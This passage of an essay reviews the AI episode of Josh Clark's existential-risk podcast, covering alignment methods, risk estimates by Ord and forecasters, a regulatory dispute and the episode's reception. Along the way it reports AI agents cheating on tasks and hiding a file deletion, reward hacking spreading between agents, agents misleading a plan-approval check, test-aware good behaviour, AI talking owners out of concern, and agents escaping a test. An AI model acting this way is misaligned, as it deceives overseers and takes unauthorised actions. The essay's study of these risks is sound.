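Farquhar's comparison with fossil fuels applies even if the machine doesn't resist being switched off. People know that burning coal and oil does damage, and nobody is physically stopping them from closing the power stations. But their homes, food and jobs depend on the energy, so they keep burning the fuel. A machine that had spent years running hospitals, markets and electricity grids might be just as hard to give up. The comparison fits a slow rise of AI better than an intelligence explosion over a few days, which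 would leave people no time to become dependent on the machine.

Unlike coal, a superintelligence could also argue back. It could promise a cure to someone whose child is ill, or persuade its owners that its alarming behaviour was a harmless fault. Clark thinks it would be very good at this. Its owners might not need much persuading, since they would be making money from it, and he argues that the pursuit of profit already gives companies a reason to cut corners on safety.

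### What developers do instead

No leading AI company uses either of Clark's routes. Developers first train a network on an enormous amount of human writing until it can continue almost any text, then adjust its behaviour.

One way to do this is with human feedback. People choose the better of two answers to the same request. The developers train a second network to predict these choices by giving each answer a score. If the scores are r₁ and r₂, the predicted chance that people prefer the first answer is 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)), so equal scores mean 50 percent and a lead of one point means about 73 percent. The developers then use reinforcement learning to train the original network towards high-scoring answers. Meta used more than 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat.

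Another way is to write principles down, as Anthropic does in the "constitution" it publishes for its Claude models. In the version of the method it introduced in 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using such principles, and a model also does some of the comparing of answers that people would otherwise do.

In 2004, Yudkowsky argued against both ideas. He warned that a machine built to maximise presses of a "reward button" might fill the solar system with ever larger records of its own reward. A list of moral principles, he argued, would leave out most of what people care about and would make sense only to a mind that was already human. Today's models weaken this last objection because they are trained on so much human writing that they usually interpret a principle roughly as intended. In that respect they resemble a very loose form of emulation that copies what people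 wrote rather than how their brains work. A list could still leave out much of what people care about, and there is still the question of whose values count. At present, the companies' staff and the people they pay to compare answers have much more say than everyone else.

Independent testers can measure some of the results. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives an example in which an agent had to free up storage space, deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion.

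| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceX | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Encouragingly, such cheating is evidently not a fixed property of capable models, since some of the most capable cheat least. Cheating also matters beyond these tasks because, as InternetUA notes, Anthropic found in August that models that learned to cheat in training went on to worse misbehaviour elsewhere. But a low score could mean either that a model has no inclination to cheat or that it recognised the test. That may be a minor caveat for current models, but a superintelligence that behaved well only because it recognised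 a test would be an example of Bostrom's treacherous turn.

The scores may not hold when today's models work together. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with six leading models and more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone did so 94 percent of the time after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Most copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected", so catching one cheat is not enough if other agents have already seen it. In networks of 256 agents, 44 percent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 percent of the rest.

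AI can also help correct AI. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 to work on ten failures, including deception, flattery and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents devised training methods, tried them on a small open model for about half an hour at a time, and shared their findings. The best methods reduced all ten failures, including on a test the agents didn't know about, and also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

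The agents also beat the best ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures that the researchers tackled. The comparison favored the agents, since the researchers had up to eight hours and could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues caught agents cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs. Most had resubmitted the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but eight tried to mislead the program that approved their plans.

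In the part of the paper closest to Clark's problem, a weaker model aligns a stronger one, the reverse of the usual order. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which then scored 65 percent on an alignment audit. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 were close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on the index the researchers used. People would need to align a superintelligence in a similar way, but on a far larger scale.

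All of this work also needs a failure that somebody has already noticed and can measure. Chen and colleagues warn that agents have nothing to improve against when a failure is new or rare, and that alignment may advance more slowly than ability because feedback on ability is easier to get. The list of tests is therefore incomplete in the same way that earlier lists of principles were.

### The price of caution

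Clark's point about profit has since gained support from Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, one of the companies in the race. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he warned that commercial incentives can spur "a race to the bottom" and called for slower progress. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he argued that people are less likely to lose control of a model if its developers are "willing (or required)" to withhold it at signs of trouble.

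Amodei wants laws that require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the companies, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) describes this as a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, the process at the centre of Clark's episode.

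David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to *AI leaders beg* (Axios, December 2026). Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage, for example with rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow. Sacks had already told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that the fear of AI was "becoming a panic". He still thinks that companies should face the consequences of their mistakes. He would rely on product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, rather than government approval (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

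Liability works well for accidents like the one that killed Robert Williams, because the prospect of a large verdict gives companies a reason to install an alarm next time. It works much less well for the danger Clark has in mind, because nobody would be left to sue and "there are no do-overs," as he told TechRadar.

The suspicion of self-interest is still reasonable. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei about commercial incentives but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf objects to letting the industry police itself. Outside testers and a government veto would partly meet that objection, provided the companies did not choose the testers or write the rules. If slowing down stays voluntary, the people who would lose the most money by it will decide whether it happens.

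## How Clark ranks AI among other dangers, and how the episode was received

How much delay people should accept depends partly on how dangerous AI is compared with other existential risks. When a StarTalk listener asked what the biggest existential risk was, Clark said it was "probably" AI. He was passing on the view of the people he had read and interviewed, and when Tyson asked whether he agreed, he replied, "They've convinced me."

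Clark's reason for ranking AI first was that researchers are getting better at building it much faster than they are learning to make it friendly. That explains why AI is dangerous, but the ranking also depends on the other dangers being smaller. Much of the series is about those other dangers.

### The dangers that rank lower

Clark doesn't count climate change as an existential risk. He told TechRadar that it could be "horrible for humanity" and set people back to the Stone Age, but that survivors could rebuild over tens of thousands of years, probably faster than the first time because they would still have some of today's knowledge. TechRadar reversed his argument in its headline, which describes AI sending people back to the Stone Age. Clark had mentioned the Stone Age as something people could recover from.

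Clark may be too confident that civilization could rebuild. The first industrial societies grew by burning easily accessible coal and oil, and their successors would find much less left. Climate change could also make other dangers worse, for example by setting nuclear-armed countries against each other over food or water.

Tyson expected nuclear war to be on the list. Clark said he had "considered it, but then decided no", and gave no reason. Presumably he thought some people would survive a nuclear war and could rebuild.

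Clark covers natural disasters in a separate episode. HowStuffWorks describes at least five mass extinctions, including one in which a gamma-ray burst (a beam of intense radiation from space) left only four percent of life alive. This seems to combine two events. Some scientists suspect a burst in the Ordovician extinction, about 445 million years ago, but the four percent figure fits the Permian extinction, nearly 200 million years later, which most geologists attribute to volcanoes. Clark concluded that such disasters are "quite rare and probably not going to happen".

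The natural risk of human extinction is almost certainly well below one percent per century. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whom Clark interviewed for several episodes, told the podcast Clearer Thinking that humans have been around for at least 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1 in 100 chance of wiping them out each century, their chance of lasting this long would be 0.99²⁰⁰⁰, or about two in a billion. With a risk of 1 in 1,000 per century it would be 14 percent, and with 1 in 10,000 it would be 82 percent. The method has a flaw, because only a species that survived can make this calculation, but other mammal species tend to last for around a million years, which also suggests that the natural risk is low.

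Nobody can do this calculation for a superintelligence, because there has never been one. AI's place at the top of the list therefore depends on arguments like Good's and Bostrom's, which makes it much less certain than the asteroid's place near the bottom.

Engineered diseases are a more serious rival to AI. According to the episode summary in iHeartPodcasts' *The End Of The World with Josh Clark*, the 1918 flu killed 50 million people in four months, and laboratories are now making even more dangerous pathogens. Fifty million is a common estimate for the whole pandemic, which lasted about two years. In Future of Life Institute's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond* (2018), a podcast from a non-profit that works on these risks, Clark said he was shaken by how many laboratory accidents are reported each year, and even more by the fact that some laboratories don't have to report theirs.

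The anonymous listener who objected to the paperclip story doubted that even an engineered virus would kill everyone, since nature has had plenty of time to produce such a plague and never has. That is somewhat reassuring, but natural selection doesn't favour a virus that runs out of hosts, whereas a person could deliberately combine the worst features of several viruses. A better reason to rank AI as the greater danger is that a virus can't search for the people it missed. It would have to reach every remote island and submarine by chance, while a hostile superintelligence could plan around whatever the survivors did.

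The least worrying danger in the series is probably a physics experiment gone wrong. Physicists point out that cosmic rays, which are particles from space, have struck the Earth for billions of years with more energy than any collider can produce, without destroying it. In iHeartPodcasts' *End* (2018), the last episode before an epilogue, Clark questions whether cosmic rays are a good enough model. The two cases do differ, because a tiny black hole made by a cosmic ray would fly straight through the Earth, while one made by two colliding beams might be slow enough to stay inside. But in 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano answered that worry by pointing out that white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even the fast black holes, have survived too. Clark thanks Mangano in his credits.

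### Ord's estimates

Ord later estimated the risks from most of these dangers in his book *The Precipice* (2020), giving for each the chance that it causes an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years.

| Danger | Ord's estimate | Clark's view |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | Probably the biggest risk |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | Existential risk, with its own episode |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | Considered and left out |
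| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | Not an existential risk |
| All natural risks | 1 in 10,000 | "Quite rare" |
| Asteroids and comets | 1 in 1,000,000 | Included in natural risks |
| Everything together | 1 in 6 | "Very low chance" of reaching safety |

Ord warned that any of these estimates could easily be three times too high or too low. The figure for AI could then be from 1 in 30 to 3 in 10, and for engineered pandemics from 1 in 90 to 1 in 10, so engineered pandemics might be the greater danger. Nuclear war would still rank far below both. Ord also gave climate change and nuclear war small chances where Clark gave them none, which seems wiser, since nobody can be sure that survivors would recover.

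Ord worked at Bostrom's institute, so his agreement with Clark is not independent support. *Forecasting Existential Risks* (2023), by Ezra Karger and colleagues, provides independent support by reporting the results of a 2022 forecasting tournament. Half of the forecasters were experts on various risks, and the other half were "superforecasters", people with a strong record of predicting world events. The median expert gave AI a 3 percent chance of causing human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave it 0.38 percent. Both groups considered AI more likely to cause extinction than nuclear war or engineered diseases.

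Clark's ranking is easier to defend than any particular number. The two groups differed by a factor of eight on AI, and months of argument did little to narrow the gap. They also made their forecasts before ChatGPT came out, so their numbers may be out of date.

Ord revisited his own estimates in a 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*. He thought the risk from climate change had fallen, because the most extreme warming now looked less likely, and that the risk from nuclear war had risen after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. On AI, he was encouraged that language models pick up a lot about human values from the text they learn from, but worried that companies had started racing each other to build them.

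### Low odds and high hopes

Clark is much more pessimistic than Ord. On StarTalk he gave humanity "a very low chance" of reaching technological maturity, when people have safely mastered their most powerful inventions, though he was "deeply hopeful" that humanity would reach it. He expects that to take one to three centuries. If Ord's 1 in 6 risk applied to each of three centuries, the chance of surviving all three would be (5/6)³, or 58 percent. For that chance to be as low as 10 percent, the risk would have to be about 54 percent in each century.

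Part of Clark's pessimism seems to come from the Great Filter. If other civilisations have all destroyed themselves, humanity's chances are poor. But Anders Sandberg told the Future of Life Institute that an empty sky is not very surprising. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the galaxy contains 1,000 other civilisations and a 90 percent chance that it contains none. The average is 100, which makes the silence look strange, but the galaxy is probably empty. Sandberg argued that the real uncertainty about how life begins is large enough to have this effect. The filter could then be far in the past, at the origin of life or of intelligence, and the silence would be no reason to expect disaster. Ord co-authored this work, so two of Clark's own experts had weakened one of his main reasons for pessimism.

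AI is also a poor candidate for the Great Filter, even if it is the biggest existential risk. A machine that wiped out its makers would outlast them, and if machines like Bostrom's paperclip maker were common, astronomers might expect to see signs of at least one. An engineered plague would better explain the lack of any sign of alien civilizations, because it leaves nobody behind.

Clark was also quick to assume that the danger was close. When a StarTalk listener asked about the singularity, which he described as the point where machines become self-aware and superintelligent, he said that "all the components" already existed. He reasoned that it could happen at any time because it was possible, but something possible can still take years to achieve. An atomic bomb was possible in 1939, and building one took more than 100,000 people and several years. In *End*, he says that a "vast number"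 of neural networks capable of recursive self-improvement are created and deployed every day. The networks of 2018 improved with training but did not rewrite themselves.

Clark's main example in that episode is the atomic bomb. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might set off a reaction in the air's nitrogen and burn away the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, who was in charge, had Teller and others calculate the risk. According to the writer Pearl Buck, who interviewed Compton in 1959, he had decided to stop the project if the chance of this was more than about three in a million. Some of the physicists later insisted that there had been no chance at all, and that Compton misspoke or Buck misunderstood him.

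Clark thinks Compton handled the problem almost perfectly, but he is uncomfortable that one man chose the threshold for 2.3 billion people. Nobody asked them whether winning the war was worth the risk. A three in a million chance of killing them all amounts to 6,900 deaths on average, not counting people who would have been born later.

The comparison with AI is useful mostly because of how the two cases differ. Teller's group knew roughly how much energy the bomb would release and that a runaway reaction would need enormously more. AI researchers have no equivalent calculation. If a company today set Compton's limit for a new model, its staff could not reliably tell whether they had exceeded it.

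### What Clark asks listeners to do

Clark gives several reasons why people neglect these dangers. According to iHeartPodcasts, the episode before *End*, "Embracing Catastrophe", is about mental biases, the difficulty of getting countries to cooperate, and a tendency to see future generations as freeloaders. That tendency makes a certain selfish sense, because people alive today would pay for the precautions, while most of those who benefit haven't been born and can't contribute. Countries are similarly tempted to let others pay for safety while they profit from going faster.

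Governments are not well placed to help. Ord says in *End* that the officials he talked to, even in a country as large as the United Kingdom, tended to regard saving civilisation as too long a task for a five-year election cycle and above their pay grade, although there was nobody above them to pass it to.

Clark wants a movement to address existential risks. He asks listeners to talk about these risks until doing so no longer sounds mad, to read the research, and to question the politicians who represent them. He asks scientists to study the dangers of their own work and publish what they find. He also wants people to start settling space, so that one disaster on Earth couldn't kill everyone. That would help against an asteroid or a plague, but probably not against a superintelligence, because it could also build rockets.

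Clark's model for campaigning against existential risks is the environmental movement. Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* warned about pesticides in 1962, and within ten years governments were setting up environmental agencies. But Carson could point to dead birds. Today's campaigners have to rely on smaller warnings than a previous human extinction, such as the OpenAI agents that broke out of their test.

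Clark is less persuasive about countries that refuse to cooperate. He says that invading one and toppling its government, even an elected one, would in a "strictly rational sense" be the most logical thing to do, and that people hold back because they aren't strictly rational. But a rational person would also have reasons to hesitate. The threat might be a false alarm, and an invasion could start a nuclear war and would give every other country a reason to hide its research.

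Some of what Clark hoped for has happened, though there is no sign that the podcast had much to do with any of it. He told TechRadar that the first step was to get researchers to admit that the problem was real. In 2023 hundreds of them, including Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Farquhar says in *End* that Bostrom's institute should prod AI researchers into taking over the work and then step aside. The institute closed in 2024, and Farquhar now works on AI safety at Google DeepMind.

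### Reception

Most published reactions to the series were friendly, but few examined its argument about AI closely. Tyson had planned to name asteroids as the greatest risk, because one would make everyone extinct, "including the AI", but he told Clark, "I like your answer better." Asteroids outrank AI only in how much damage one would do. Ord put the chance that an asteroid more than 10 kilometres across, like the one that killed the dinosaurs, will hit Earth in the next century below 1 in 150 million.

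Tyson said that a podcast with Sam Harris, rather than any of Clark's arguments, had changed his mind. The podcast discussed whether people could keep an AI in a box, and it convinced him that "it gets out every time".

Ariel Conn, who hosted the Future of Life Institute's podcast, had listened to the whole series and called it a "really wonderful introduction to existential risks". Her employer campaigns on those risks, so she was a very sympathetic reviewer. Clark told her that he had come across one of Bostrom's papers in about 2005 and found it fascinating, but only became alarmed while making the series, which took him well over a year. He also said his grasp of AI at the start was "beyond elementary", meaning very poor. That may be why the episode explains Bostrom's philosophy better than it explains how neural networks learn.

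TechRadar was sympathetic too, and quoted nobody who disagreed. It said Eric Horvitz of Microsoft shared the fear that people would lose a conflict with a superintelligence, but Horvitz had said in 2015 that he didn't think people would lose control of AI.

Rackoff (2019) reviewed the series for the podcast company Quill in *The End Of The World with Josh Clark* and praised its "low key, factual tone" and research. She recommended the first episode, about why we haven't found aliens, and didn't discuss AI. She mistakenly wrote that the series has no guests or interviews.

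Listeners rate the series highly, with an average of 4.9 out of 5 from 10,379 ratings on four apps, according to a listing for iHeartPodcasts. Those ratings are for the whole series, not the AI episode alone, and they come from people who chose to listen and rate it. Anyone who disliked the first episode probably never reached the fifth, which covers AI.

One reviewer on Apple's page for iHeartPodcasts remembered Yudkowsky's line in the AI episode about AI wanting people's atoms as the "fact of the podcast." The line is clearly effective, perhaps too effective, because Yudkowsky meant it as a prediction about a machine that doesn't exist. Another reviewer found the series interesting at some times and terrifying at others.

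The anonymous listener was more critical than any of the professionals, and thought the AI episode was a "perfectly fine overview" of conventional views but broke no new ground. That seems right, though Clark never claimed to have new ideas. Published criticism of the episode by AI researchers is hard to find, perhaps only because few of them heard it.

Clark told StarTalk that he was planning a weekly follow-up to keep listeners up to date. It never appeared on the original feed, where the newest episode as of August 2026 was the epilogue from 5 December 2018, according to iHeartPodcasts. One of the Apple reviewers was still hoping for a second season because so much had developed since the first.
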